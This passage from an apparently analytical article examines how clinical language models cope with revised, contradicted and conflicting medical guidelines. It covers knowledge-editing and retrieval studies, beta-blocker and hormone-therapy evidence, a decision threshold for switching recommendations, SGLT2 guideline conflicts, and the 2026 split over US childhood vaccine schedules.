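Fine-tuning costs more, because it needs access to the weights, a set of examples and a fresh round of testing. Wu and colleagues combined it with retrieval. For a question x with a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₀, direct preference optimisation minimises

−log σ( β [ log(p(y₁|x) / q(y₁|x)) − log(p(y₀|x) / q(y₀|x)) ] ),

where p is the probability under the model in training, q is the probability under the original model, β is a constant and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The expression shrinks as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, compared with where each started.

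Researchers trained three small models on DriftMedQA's 195 pairs until the models picked the current recommendation every time. To test retrieval, they stored the 195 current recommendations and gave the model the two closest matches to each question. The search found the right recommendation 92% of the time.

The table gives the conflict ratio for the two models that retrieval alone made worse. This ratio reflects how often a model approves both versions of a pair.

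| Model | Neither remedy | Retrieval alone | Fine-tuning alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 0.34 | 0.40 | below 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.26 |

With retrieval alone, both models also rejected less of the altered advice. Wu and colleagues suspect that retrieved text can lead a model to affirm a flawed plan when the detail that makes it wrong doesn't stand out. That seems plausible because the current recommendation and its altered version often differ by only one number or drug, and a small model may treat the near match as support.

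The combination gave the lowest conflict ratio for every model that received it. But the training pairs and test scenarios came from the same 195 recommendations, so the experiment shows that a model can apply memorised revisions to new patients, but not how it would handle revisions it wasn't trained on. Although Llama-3-8B had memorised the right versions and usually had the right text in its input, it still approved both versions in about a quarter of the pairs where it approved at least one.

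The form of the training examples matters too. Huang and colleagues turned cancer guidelines from 2026 into 2,530 training items for Qwen3-4B. In the best format, several patient cases share one list of answers that mixes current and non-current options, and the model has to match each patient to the right one. Training on this format raised the model's accuracy at cancer staging from 57.6% to 64.8%. Formats with one case per item reached 61.5% to 62.7%, and at most 63.4% with nearly three times as much training text.

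Huang and colleagues also measured how each kind of update affected the model's score on HealthBench Professional, a test of questions from clinicians' chats.

| Update to Qwen3-4B | Cancer staging | Clinicians' questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 0.247 |
| Fine-tuning, best format | 64.8% | 0.263 |
| Ordinary retrieval | 59.6% | 0.177 |
| Editing through a memory (RECIPE) | 63.8% | 0.099 |
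| Editing the weights (AlphaEdit) | 57.9% | 0.087 |

The retrieval result may be partly due to the search returning passages about cancer for questions on other subjects, which a better search could avoid. The staging column is also weak evidence about superseded advice in particular, because an earlier staging rule would give a different answer in only 2.5% of the 1,992 cases, or about 50. On those, the best format raised accuracy from 56.0% to 62.0%, a gain of about three cases.

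### Editing a single fact

The last two rows of that table are forms of knowledge editing, which tries to change one fact and leave the rest of the model alone. One family of methods alters the weights. These methods treat a layer of the network as a store that turns a key, a list of numbers computed from the words of the question, into a value that steers the answer. If W is the layer's matrix of weights, k is the key for the fact and v is the value that would produce the new answer, the method looks for a change Δ such that

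(W + Δ)k = v,

while Δk′ stays close to zero for the keys k′ of other facts. AlphaEdit enforces the second condition by allowing only changes that have no effect on a protected set of keys.

Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested six editing methods on medical exam questions, using their benchmark, MedEditBench. They picked questions that a model got wrong from memory but right when given the explanation, and edited the correct answer into the model. They then asked the model the same question, a question about a new patient case that depends on the same fact, and an unrelated question it had previously answered correctly.

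On questions from Indian medical entrance exams, AlphaEdit got Llama-3.1-8B to answer 43.9% of the edited questions and 31.2% of the new cases correctly. The model kept 86.7% of its earlier correct answers.

Even these modest scores overstate how well the method works. Each question has four options, so a model that answered at random after the edit would get about 25% right. Chen and colleagues also shuffled the options of the edited questions, which alone can turn a wrong answer into a right one. An older method, MEMIT, scored 25.2% on the new cases, no better than guessing. Editing the model with a written explanation instead of just the answer improved results by 6.3% to 11.3% on average, depending on the model.

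The 2026 sepsis guideline has 46 new statements, so a single guideline can require dozens of edits. Llama-3.1-8B solved 77.9% of a set of school arithmetic problems before any edits. After 100 edits with MEMIT, it solved none and its output was unreadable. With AlphaEdit, it still solved 76.5%, but its accuracy on medical questions from another exam collection fell by 9.5%. The same accuracy fell by 28.3% in Qwen2.5-7B.

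Another family of methods stores new facts in a separate memory and leaves the model's weights unchanged. *MedREK* (Xia, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that compares each question with the stored facts. If the closest fact is similar enough, the system adds a few trained vectors to the model's input, where they act like extra words. Otherwise the model answers as usual.

Matching questions to stored facts is difficult because medical facts often resemble one another. For a question about drugs that interact with clofedanol, the earlier system RECIPE fetched an entry about camostat. MedREK makes far fewer such mistakes. With 100 edits stored at once, it fetched the right fact for 99.74% of the edited questions in one test set, but the model scored only 78.0% on giving the new answer. Fetching the right fact therefore did not ensure that the model would apply it, even when the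 revision involved only one fact.

Xia and colleagues' other test set, MedVersa, replaces true facts with false ones. For example, it changes the treatment for multiple carboxylase deficiency from biotin to thiamine. Because the new answers are false, the model is unlikely to have learned them already, but swapping one word for another is much simpler than revising a recommendation with several conditions.

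Editing a fact may also leave advice that depends on it unchanged. Chen and colleagues cite tests by Cohen and colleagues in which most methods changed the target fact but often failed to update related facts. Chen and colleagues did not themselves test whether this happens in medicine.

Suppose a developer edits a model's intensive-care blood-sugar target from 80–110 mg/dl to 140–180, and a nurse then asks what to do about a reading of 130 in a patient on an insulin infusion. That reading is above the old range, which would mean giving more insulin, but below the new one, which would mean giving less. The nurse's question may produce a different key from the one the developer edited, so the model could state the new target correctly when asked for it but still advise more insulin for this patient.

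### Checking one revision part by part

A checklist makes omissions like these easier to see. The table applies one to the 2009 American revision of the 2004 blood-sugar limit.

| Part | Revised advice | How an answer could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Patients in intensive care | Applies the range to people managing diabetes at home |
| Threshold | Start insulin at a threshold no higher than 180 mg/dl | Gives the range but not when to start |
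| Dose | Enough insulin to keep blood sugar between 140 and 180 | Adds infusion rates from the old protocol |
| Strength | A recommendation | Writes "must" or "may consider" |
| Exceptions | None that allows a target below 110 | Keeps 80 to 110 for surgical patients |
| Withdrawn steps | The limit of 110 no longer applies | Still raises insulin at a reading of 130 |

A grader can mark each part as correct, missing or superseded. This is more informative than a single verdict on the whole answer and penalises long recommendations less heavily.

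The steps that a revision withdraws are the easiest part of it to miss. Huang and colleagues give an example from the 2026 US guideline on thyroid cancer. For patients with a locally invasive tumour that surgeons can't remove, a whole-body scan with radioactive iodine used to be routine. The guideline now puts immediate radiotherapy or drug treatment first. An answer that recommends the scan before radiotherapy includes the new treatment but delays it.

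A developer can store these parts as separate fields in the recommendation's record and ask the model to address each one. In a second request, the developer can ask the model to compare the draft with the record and list whatever is missing. The instructions should tell the model not to fill empty fields from memory. None of these studies tested this procedure, but it targets omissions, which the ChronoEvo prompt did not.

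### When the operator cannot change the weights

A hospital that uses a closed model through a supplier can't edit the model. The hospital usually can't add a memory like MedREK's either, because that requires inserting trained vectors, and suppliers' services normally accept only text, images or files. Some suppliers offer fine-tuning, but the hospital would then have to approve the fine-tuned model as a new release.

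The choice of model probably matters most. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of fully incorporating revisions was 19.4 percentage points higher than Qwen3-4B's, while the stronger prompt raised Qwen3-4B's rate by less than one point. The next step is to supply the relevant section of the current guideline, since models in Bergamaschi and colleagues' study did better with that section than with the whole page. Once the software has removed expired documents, an instruction to favour the revision is worth adding because it reduces leftover advice with almost no drawback.

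The hospital should test the model on its pairs of old and new advice with retrieval switched on and off, particularly if the model is small. Retrieval alone reduced contradictions in most of the models Wu and colleagues tested, but it increased them in Llama-3-8B by enough to make the product less safe. An operator who does control the weights has better evidence for combining retrieval with fine-tuning than for editing facts one at a time.

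For reversed practices, where leaving out a condition could be fatal, the product can show the guideline's own wording above the model's answer. The clinician can then read the whole recommendation even if the model omits part of it.

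## Choosing an answer when new evidence contradicts the current guideline

Showing clinicians the guideline's wording only helps if the guideline is right. When a decisive trial contradicts a guideline that hasn't been updated yet, a model can't follow both the guideline and the evidence, so whoever runs the model has to decide which takes priority.

### What the model could follow

The obvious choice is to follow the current guideline. Its panel has read the trials, weighed benefits against harms and costs, and published its reasons, and any clinician can check the model's answer against the text. The main problem is that the panel takes time to update the guideline, so the model keeps recommending a practice after trials have shown that it doesn't work.

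Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, raise two objections besides the delay. Following a guideline may protect a doctor from a malpractice claim, while departing from one is not malpractice in itself. They argue that a model grounded in guidelines can therefore produce reasoning that is "merely defensible rather than accurate". Guidelines also simplify, because people have to be able to read their decision trees.

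One example is an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen feet. OpenEvidence proposed a plan that it called guideline-directed, which included raising her dose of furosemide, the diuretic she took for the swelling. Her doctor had worked out that another drug, diltiazem, was causing the swelling, so he replaced it and lowered the furosemide. One hand-picked case can't show how often this happens, and a new guideline might have had the same gap. A second example has more to do with outdated guidance. For a patient at the Mayo Clinic, OpenEvidence relied on guidelines from 2018 instead of newer ones.

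Kaul and Khurshid want developers to train and test models on what happened to real patients after treatment. But 702 of the 789 published evaluations that nominally dealt with treatment used guidelines or human opinion as the answer key, so a model that rightly departed from an outdated guideline would usually score lower.

The case for following the best evidence is that it gives the right answer soonest. Models can use new evidence if they receive it. Kaul and Khurshid asked Gemini about ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, for a patient with unexplained pancreatitis. Given only the drug's official label, Gemini accepted "ineffective" as the correct answer. When they added a published case report, Gemini chose "effective, with low certainty" for this patient but still chose "ineffective" for an invented patient whose pancreatitis came from alcohol. The test was easy, though, because the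 case report described the same patient as the question.

It is harder to decide which evidence is best. Trials can be too small, lose patients to follow-up or enroll only unusual patients. Kaul and Khurshid accept this but reply that researchers can estimate such biases from a trial's design and correct for them. Defenders of guidelines can answer that panels already weigh the evidence when no single trial settles a question, and that panel members put their names to the result. In 2001 the Leuven trial was the best evidence on blood sugar control in intensive care, and a model that had followed it immediately would have given harmful advice for years.

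A hospital's protocol fits its drugs, equipment and staffing, and the nurses already know it. If the model contradicts it, two people treating the same patient may work to different targets. But a local protocol is often the last document anyone updates, and it seldom gives the reasons that would let a reader notice it is out of date. It also doesn't help a patient asking from home.

The model could instead report all three. This is the most honest option and lets the clinician judge, but the answer is slow to read, and a doctor on a night shift may finish it without knowing what to do. It can also make a single weak trial look as reliable as a well-supported recommendation. A workable compromise is to lead with one recommendation and mention the others only when they would change the treatment.

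### Beta-blockers after a heart attack

Trials in the early 1980s showed that beta-blockers, which slow the heart and lower blood pressure, saved lives after a heart attack. In one trial, 7.2% of patients on the beta-blocker propranolol died, compared with 9.8% on placebo. The benefit may be smaller now, because doctors then had few of today's treatments, such as reopening the blocked artery with a stent.

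The case for the drugs depends largely on the patient's ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. Nobody disputes the drugs' value when it is below 40%, but there is disagreement about patients at 50% or above, whose hearts still pump normally.

The table shows the recent trials and the analyses that pooled them. The hazard ratio compares the rate of bad outcomes with and without the drug, and a ratio below 1 favours the drug.

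| Study | Patients | Ejection fraction | Outcomes counted | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REDUCE-AMI, 2024 | 5,020 | 50% or above | Death, heart attack | 0.96 (0.79–1.16) |
| REBOOT, 2025 | 8,505 | above 40% | Death, heart attack, admission for heart failure | 1.04 (0.89–1.22) |
| BETAMI-DANBLOCK, 2025 | 5,574 | 40% or above | Death, heart attack, unplanned artery procedure, stroke, heart failure, dangerous arrhythmia | 0.85 (0.75–0.98) |
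| Pooled, mildly reduced | 1,885 | 40–49% | Death, heart attack, heart failure | 0.75 (0.58–0.97) |
| Pooled, preserved | 17,801 | 50% or above | Death, heart attack, heart failure | 0.97 (0.87–1.07) |

REBOOT and BETAMI-DANBLOCK seem to contradict each other. In BETAMI-DANBLOCK, 14.2% of patients on a beta-blocker had one of the listed outcomes, compared with 16.3% of patients not on one. According to the medical publisher EBSCO, most of the difference came from new heart attacks (5% versus 6.7%), while deaths were nearly equal (4.2% versus 4.4%).

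The two results conflict less than they appear to. On a logarithmic scale, their hazard ratios are about 1.9 standard errors apart, so chance could just about explain the difference. The trials also counted different outcomes. *Treatment Effect of Beta-Blocker Therapy After Acute Myocardial Infarction* points out that BETAMI-DANBLOCK enrolled more patients with a mildly reduced ejection fraction, and that its patients took statins and other protective drugs 10–30% less often, which left more events for a beta-blocker to prevent.

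Pooling individual patients' records let researchers separate the two groups. *Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction with Normal Ejection Fraction* (Kristensen, Rossello and colleagues, 2025) combined five trials, including a small Japanese one. Over a median of 3.6 years, 8.1% of patients on a beta-blocker died, had another heart attack or developed heart failure, compared with 8.3% of those not on one. There were 335 deaths with the drug and 326 without it. *The prognostic impact of beta blockers in ischemic heart failure* reports that the drug seemed to help patients with an ejection fraction of 40–49%. In that group, 11% of patients on the drug had one of these events, compared with 14% of those not on it.

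The interval for the preserved group still allows a reduction of up to 13%, or about 11 fewer events per 1,000 patients. Patients and doctors knew who was taking the drug, and 11% to 18% of patients had switched groups by six or twelve months. Such switching tends to hide a real effect. The trials also excluded anyone with another reason to take a beta-blocker. In BETAMI and DANBLOCK, this and other entry rules excluded about half of the people screened. The finding therefore applies to a large group of patients with a normal ejection fraction, but far from all of them.

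The American and European guideline bodies have not revised their heart-attack guidelines to reflect REBOOT and BETAMI-DANBLOCK. *Beta-Blocker Therapy After Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Cosentino, Cutore and colleagues, 2026) describes the current recommendations. The 2025 American heart-attack guideline strongly recommends an oral beta-blocker within 24 hours for every patient without a contraindication, whatever the ejection fraction. A separate American guideline on long-term heart disease advises reconsidering the drug after a year in stable patients with a normal ejection fraction. The 2023 European heart-attack guideline strongly recommends beta-blockers for patients with an ejection fraction up to 40% and recommends them less strongly above that. The 2026 European heart-failure guideline now strongly recommends them for patients with an ejection fraction below 50% who have heart failure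 or early signs of it.

Jernberg (2026), in *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction*, argues that the guidelines should stop recommending routine use in patients with an ejection fraction of 50% or above. He helped run REDUCE-AMI, so he has a stake in the answer, but the pooled data support him. He also notes that the American panel knew about REDUCE-AMI and left its recommendation unchanged. That was reasonable in early 2025, because the trial was not designed to detect a reduction smaller than 25%, but it is harder to defend after the pooled analysis. Specialists still disagree. In the European Society of Cardiology's *No more beta-blockers for post-myocardial infarction patients* (2026), a debate at its August congress, a speaker from Madrid argued in favour and one from Paris argued against.

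Ahmed and colleagues used this practice as one of their cases of changed official advice. A model that followed the American guideline would fail that item even though it gave the official answer.

Whether patients already taking a beta-blocker can safely stop is a separate question. The ABYSS trial randomised 3,698 patients, a median of 2.9 years after their heart attack, to stop or continue. It did not show that stopping was safe enough. The hazard ratio for death, heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular hospital admission was 1.16 (1.01–1.33) for stopping compared with continuing. The American College of Cardiology's *Stopping Beta-Blockers After Heart Attack is Safe for Low-Risk Patients* (2026) describes SMART-DECISION, which tested stopping after at least a year in stable patients and found it no worse than continuing, within a preset margin.

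Hospital admissions may explain part of this difference, because doctors may more readily admit a patient they know has stopped the drug. When researchers pooled the two trials and counted only death, heart attack and admission for heart failure, the hazard ratio was 1.01 (0.83–1.23). The 2025 trials tested whether to start beta-blockers, so a model that has learned "beta-blockers don't help" from them could wrongly tell a patient already taking one to stop.

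### Hormone therapy: a reversal that was partly revised

Doctors once prescribed hormones after menopause partly to prevent heart disease. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative reported on 16,608 women who took combined oestrogen and progestin or a placebo. For every 10,000 women treated for a year, there were about seven more coronary events, eight more strokes, eight more clots in the lungs and eight more invasive breast cancers. There were also six fewer bowel cancers and five fewer hip fractures.

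However, the women's average age was 63, about ten years older than most women who want treatment for hot flushes. Later analyses by age suggested a better balance of benefit and risk for women who start treatment before 60 or within ten years of menopause. In November 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration announced that manufacturers would remove the warnings about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from the boxed warning, the most prominent part of a drug's label. The agency kept the boxed warning about cancer of the womb lining for oestrogen taken alone.

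This did not bring back the advice from before 2002. The case for treating symptoms in younger women became stronger, but the trial's evidence against using hormones to prevent heart disease still stands. A label also differs from a guideline. Kaul and Khurshid note that a label's legal purpose is to limit what a manufacturer may claim, and that courts have declined to treat it as the standard of care.

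A developer's record of a recommendation needs to include the purpose of the treatment as well as the patient group. A model given only "hormone therapy: reversed 2002, restored 2025" would offer the therapy to a 70-year-old woman to protect her heart.

### When to switch

A developer or hospital can decide between an old recommendation and a new finding by comparing what it stands to gain and lose. Let p be the probability that the new finding holds, B the gain from switching if it does, and L the loss from switching if it doesn't. Switching is worth more than staying, on average, when

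pB > (1 − p)L,

which rearranges to

p > L / (B + L).

Suppose a hospital is considering not prescribing beta-blockers to new patients with a normal ejection fraction, and take these invented numbers for 1,000 such patients. If the drug does nothing for them, leaving it out spares them side effects that the hospital considers, together, as bad as four heart attacks, so B = 4. If the drug would prevent ten heart attacks, leaving it out allows those ten but still avoids the side effects, so L = 10 − 4 = 6. The threshold is 6 / (4 + 6) = 0.6.

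The pooled hazard ratio and its interval give a rough estimate of p. For someone who has no prior opinion about the drug and takes the trials at face value, the probability that it lowers the rate of events by 10% or more is about 8%, so p is about 0.92 for the claim that any benefit is smaller than this. Someone who thinks that switching between groups hid part of the effect might put p at 0.8, which is still above 0.6. A common mistake is to take p as one minus the trial's P value, but a P value describes how surprising the data would be if the drug did nothing.

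Switching can itself harm the patient, whether or not the new finding holds. This harm, c, is subtracted from B and added to L, so the threshold becomes (L + c) / (B + L). Cosentino and colleagues mention earlier reports of a rebound when patients stop beta-blockers. If the rebound does as much harm as two heart attacks per 1,000 patients, the threshold for stopping the drug rises to 8 / 10 = 0.8. The hospital should estimate p from the trials that tested stopping.

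The table compares these cases with two others. All its numbers are invented and count serious events per 1,000 patients.

| Decision | B | L | Switch if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a drug that may be killing patients | 20 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Not start a beta-blocker | 4 | 6 | 0.60 |
| Start a new drug in place of a proven one | 5 | 15 | 0.75 |
| Stop a beta-blocker already in use | 2 | 8 | 0.80 |

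Stopping a drug found to be harmful usually requires less evidence than starting a new one, because continued use adds to the harm and doctors can often restart the drug if the finding turns out to be wrong. A new drug may have rare side effects that its trials were too small to reveal, while the old drug's problems are more familiar.

The threshold for stopping is not always low. For tight blood-sugar control, NICE-SUGAR implied about 26 extra deaths per 1,000 patients, while Leuven implied about 34 fewer. The formula therefore gives a threshold of 34 / (26 + 34), or 0.57, because stopping a practice that really saved that many lives would have been a serious mistake. Given the size of NICE-SUGAR and the earlier failures to repeat Leuven's result, p was probably well above 0.57 by 2009.

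People who disagree about how many cases of fatigue or dizziness are as bad as one heart attack will still disagree about B and L, but to use the formula they have to write their assumptions down. A committee of clinicians should apply the formula once for each disputed recommendation and store the decision and the new evidence in the recommendation's record. If the model estimated p separately in each conversation, two doctors with the same patient could get opposite advice.

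### What developers ask of their models

Model developers' general rules also affect these answers. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, states that seeking the truth can require disagreeing with experts. Under the constitution, Claude is also meant to follow relevant professional standards, and to point out when a course of action seems mistaken while respecting the decision of the person in charge. For beta-blockers, this would mean giving the American recommendation, explaining why the newer trials cast doubt on it, and leaving the choice to the doctor.

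Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, a model should take an objective point of view and, when credible views differ, describe the main ones and explain how much support each has. This is also a reason to mention both the guideline and the pooled analysis.

These broad principles don't specify which recommendation should come first or how strong a trial must be before the model mentions it. A hospital has to write those rules into the product's instructions and then check that the model follows them.

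### Shortening the wait for a new guideline

The conflict would matter less if panels revised their advice sooner. In a living guideline, the panel keeps searching for new studies and revises individual recommendations when the evidence changes, without waiting for the next full edition. NICE's COVID-19 recommendations worked this way. The method needs permanent staff, so it suits questions that are often the subject of new trials. Whoever maintains a model also has to import many small changes instead of one large one.

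*GUIDE* (Lin, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models search for studies, screen them, extract the results and draft a recommendation. Two models do several of these steps independently, and a human expert intervenes when they disagree. Experts also confirm the question at the start, review the quality ratings and make the final decision.

Lin and colleagues tested the system on 12 questions from NICE's eye guidelines. It found 88.9% of the studies that NICE had included, and its draft recommendations agreed with NICE's 91.7% of the time. Each question took an average of 162 minutes, including 47 minutes of expert work. When the researchers removed the experts and the cross-checks, the share of relevant studies it found fell to 79.8%, and agreement with NICE on the certainty of the evidence fell from 86.1% to 68.8%.

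These results somewhat overstate how well the models would perform in practice. Each step started from NICE's own materials, so a mistake in the search couldn't affect later steps, and the models may have seen the published guidelines in training. Lin and colleagues also tested the whole process on six sets of evidence published after the model's knowledge cutoff and report that it still performed well. But missing one study in nine is a serious weakness if the missed study is BETAMI-DANBLOCK.

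The researchers then used GUIDE to update a ten-year-old recommendation on artificial lenses for cataract patients. Raters scored the new version 3.73 for clinical acceptability and the old one 1.53. Their ratings showed no clear difference between the new version and an update that people wrote unaided (P = 0.588). However, the agreement rates of 66.7% and 13.3% would fit a panel of as few as 15 people, which could easily miss a real difference. The evidence that GUIDE saves experts' time is stronger.

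Reading new evidence faster would not have solved the beta-blocker problem by itself. The American panel had seen REDUCE-AMI and judged that one trial was not enough. GUIDE could have given the panel the pooled analysis within days of its publication, but the panel would still have had to meet, agree and publish.

### An answer that shows the disagreement

Suppose that a doctor in an American hospital asks in December 2026 whether to start metoprolol, a common beta-blocker, in a 58-year-old woman. She had a heart attack yesterday, has a stent and is stable, and her ejection fraction is 58%. The hospital's protocol follows the 2025 guideline, and its committee has approved a note on the newer trials. A good answer could read:

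> The 2025 American guideline and your hospital's protocol both recommend starting an oral beta-blocker within 24 hours, whatever the ejection fraction. Newer evidence suggests that she may not benefit. In five pooled trials of 17,801 patients with an ejection fraction of at least 50%, 8.1% of those on a beta-blocker died, had another heart attack or developed heart failure over about 3.6 years, compared with 8.3% of those without one. This is good evidence against a large benefit, but a small one is still possible. The trials left out people with another reason to take the drug, so they don't apply to her if she has heart failure, atrial fibrillation, angina or uncontrolled blood pressure. If she has none of these, leaving the drug out is a reasonable option, though it departs from the guideline. Her cardiologist should make that decision with her and record the reason. These results concern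 starting a beta-blocker and are not grounds for stopping one that a patient already takes.

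## Answering when recognised bodies disagree

In the beta-blocker dispute, newer trials contradicted a guideline. Two current guidelines sometimes contradict each other, so filtering out expired documents doesn't help. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (Xie and Du, 2026) cites a review of guidelines on preventing heart disease that sorted recommendations into 124 groups by topic. The recommendations were consistent in only 44 groups (35%).

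A clinical language model needs to know why two bodies disagree, because the cause determines what a useful answer looks like.

| Cause | Example | What the answer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Different evidence dates | Kidney-function limits for a diabetes drug | Follow the newer advice and say why the older differs |
| Different weighing of the same evidence | Mammograms every year or every two years | Explain the trade-off and let the patient choose |
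| Different populations or budgets | Breast screening from 40 in the United States, from 50 in England | Give the advice for the place of treatment |
| Specialty viewpoint | Reasons to stop the same diabetes drug | Combine the warnings that apply to this patient |
| Political direction | American childhood vaccines | Report the legal position and the evidence separately |

Breast screening illustrates two of these causes. In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel, recommended a mammogram every two years for women aged 40 to 74 at average risk. The American College of Radiology recommends one every year from 40. Both bodies draw on much the same trials and computer models. Yearly screening finds some cancers sooner but causes more false alarms and needless biopsies, and the two bodies weigh these differently. Radiologists do the scans, so their specialty's viewpoint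 may also play a part. More research could make the numbers more precise, but a 42-year-old would still have to decide how many false alarms to accept for a small reduction in her risk of dying. The model should give her the numbers and help her decide.

England's National Health Service invites women for a mammogram every three years from 50 until their 71st birthday. Unlike the American task force, British screening advisers consider a programme's cost. A chatbot that tells a 45-year-old in Birmingham she is overdue for a mammogram is following American guidance. She needs to know when her first invitation will come and whether her family history entitles her to earlier checks.

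### Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors

SGLT2 inhibitors lower blood sugar by making the kidneys pass more glucose into the urine. They also protect the heart and kidneys, so several specialties write guidelines on them. Xie and Du looked for conflicts in 12 such guidelines from Chinese medical societies.

Their system first extracts drug recommendations and groups those with similar wording. Language models then turn each recommendation into a rule, C ⇒ A, where C is a condition a patient may meet and A is an action, such as recommending or forbidding a drug. One model matches the medical terms to standard codes, another turns them into statements that can be true or false of a patient ("kidney function below 45"), and a third assembles the rule. Finally, the system compares the rules in pairs using a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true at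 once.

When two rules, C₁ ⇒ A₁ and C₂ ⇒ A₂, have opposite actions, the solver checks whether a patient could meet both conditions and whether a patient could meet only one.

- If C₁ and C₂ always hold together, the rules cover exactly the same patients. Xie and Du call this an intrinsic conflict.
- If every patient who meets C₁ also meets C₂, but not the reverse, it is an implication conflict.
- If some patients meet both conditions and others meet only one, it is a local conflict.

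For example, one rule recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor for patients with type 2 diabetes and an eGFR of 30 to 45. The eGFR estimates how fast the kidneys filter blood, and lower numbers mean worse function. Another rule forbids the drug in patients with symptoms of low blood pressure. These rules are in local conflict because some patients meet both conditions.

The solver found 2,442 local conflicts, 115 implication conflicts and 37 intrinsic conflicts. By these counts, 94% of the conflicts are local, although the abstract gives 90.6%. Xie and Du conclude that guidelines for single diseases fail patients who have several.

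That conclusion is too strong for this evidence. Every rule that recommends a drug can conflict with every rule that forbids it in particular circumstances, so 50 recommendations and 49 warnings could produce 2,450 conflicts. The definition of a conflict also doesn't require the two rules to come from different societies. A nephrologist who recommends the drug for the kidneys would presumably agree that it's a bad idea for someone who faints on standing. The 37 intrinsic conflicts are a better measure of real disagreement. In one of them, one rule recommends continuing the drug in patients on dialysis or with an eGFR below 15, and the other recommends stopping it.

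Some guidelines differ because the newer ones use later evidence. Older guidelines often exclude patients with an eGFR below 30, while newer ones lower the limit to 25 or 20, or drop it for some uses. For a patient with an eGFR of 27, a model should follow the newer guideline and mention that the older limit reflects earlier evidence. But dates don't resolve every disagreement. Two of the guidelines both came out in 2023 and contradict each other on empagliflozin, one of these drugs, for patients with an eGFR of 30 to 45.

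Other differences come from specialty. Endocrinologists worry most about ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, and their guidelines typically advise stopping the drug when ketones appear. Cardiologists watch for low blood pressure. Nephrologists expect a small, reversible drop in eGFR at the start of treatment and don't stop the drug for it. If potassium rises, they adjust the patient's other drugs. These warnings are mostly compatible, so the model should give all of them to a patient with diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease, rather than follow one guideline and omit the other specialties' warnings.

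The recommended drug combinations differ too. The cardiology guidelines recommend four kinds of drug for heart failure, including a beta-blocker. The nephrology guidelines emphasise three for protecting the heart and kidneys and don't explicitly recommend a beta-blocker. A model should not treat this omission as advice against using one.

Language models don't reliably find such conflicts on their own. On a test set of 226 pairs of rules, GPT-5 found 18 of the 97 conflicts, and the other three models found between 8 and 14. The solver-based system found 87. The test favours that system somewhat, because Xie and Du built the set from its output and then had experts correct the labels. The language models may also have skipped pairs that a doctor wouldn't call a conflict. All four models date from 2025. However, 20% of the rules the solver-based system wrote contained an error, most often a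 missing condition such as the diagnosis in a chapter's heading. An operator could still use a tool like this to list possible conflicts for a clinician to check before the documents go into the model's collection.

### American advice for patients elsewhere

The Google study by Bergamaschi and colleagues, which also tested revised guidance, measured how well Gemini models adapt their answers to a region. BMJ Best Practice has separate American and International editions for 82 topics on which advice differs. The researchers used these topics to make 731 pairs of scenarios. The prompt named the region, and the American answer was correct in one version and the International answer in the other.

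The table shows average adherence across seven models. The first two rows are calculated from the reported averages and changes.

| Text supplied | American version | International version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2% | 58.1% | 11.1 points |
| Web search results | 68.8% | 62.3% | 6.5 points |
| The matching edition | 82.4% | 77.0% | 5.4 points |

Search raised the International score by only 4.2 points, partly because it also returned American pages. Supplying the matching edition raised it by 18.9 points. Supplying the wrong region's edition lowered scores for both versions below the no-reference scores in the first row, so a British hospital that loads an American reference may end up with a worse product than if it had loaded nothing.

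About half of the gap remained even when the model was given the right document. Some of that may be because the model followed American practice instead of the document, and some because the International cases are harder. The International edition combines British, European, Australasian and American sources, so a good score on it doesn't show that a model can answer correctly under any one country's rules.

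On International cases, the models sometimes mentioned the NHS or a 999 ambulance call while applying American thresholds, so a British doctor might assume the advice was British too. The gap could well be wider in practice, because real users often don't name their country.

### The split over American childhood vaccines

In the Google scenarios, each region had one correct answer, but official bodies within the United States make different recommendations on childhood vaccines.

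American states used to rely mostly on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and its panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, for vaccine recommendations. Some states began to separate their recommendations from the CDC's in 2025 because they expected federal changes, according to Kates and Bell (2026) in *State Recommendations for Routine Childhood Vaccines*. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. replaced all 17 members of the panel. In December 2025 the new panel weakened the recommendation on hepatitis B vaccine for newborns, and on 5 January 2026 the CDC shortened the list of vaccines recommended for all children. It did so without consulting the panel or explaining why, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CDC's Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule*.

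The American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for children's doctors, published its own vaccine schedule on 26 January. It said the CDC's version "no longer offers the optimal way to prevent illnesses in children", in a statement quoted in CIDRAP's *The State of US Vaccine Policy*. Twelve other medical organisations endorsed the academy's schedule.

The academy and other groups also went to court. On 16 March, District Judge Brian Murphy blocked the January cuts, set aside the new panel's votes and barred 13 of Kennedy's appointees from serving. The government appealed only against the ruling on the appointees, as Raymond (2026) reports in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*. At the hearing on 6 October, the chief appeals judge said Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to block the appointees. The panel had not met since March.

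President Trump signed two executive orders. The second, the White House's *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026), sets out its own list. A model that searches for "the official schedule" may therefore find any of four schedules.

| Recommendations | Diseases covered for all children | Position after the October hearing |
|---|---|---|
| CDC, before the changes | 18 in 2024 | Restored by the March ruling |
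| CDC, 5 January 2026 | 11 | Blocked, and the government has not appealed this part |
| American Academy of Pediatrics, 26 January 2026 | 18 | In use, and adopted by many states |
| White House, 10 August 2026 | 11 | Presidential policy, with no enforceable rights for anyone |

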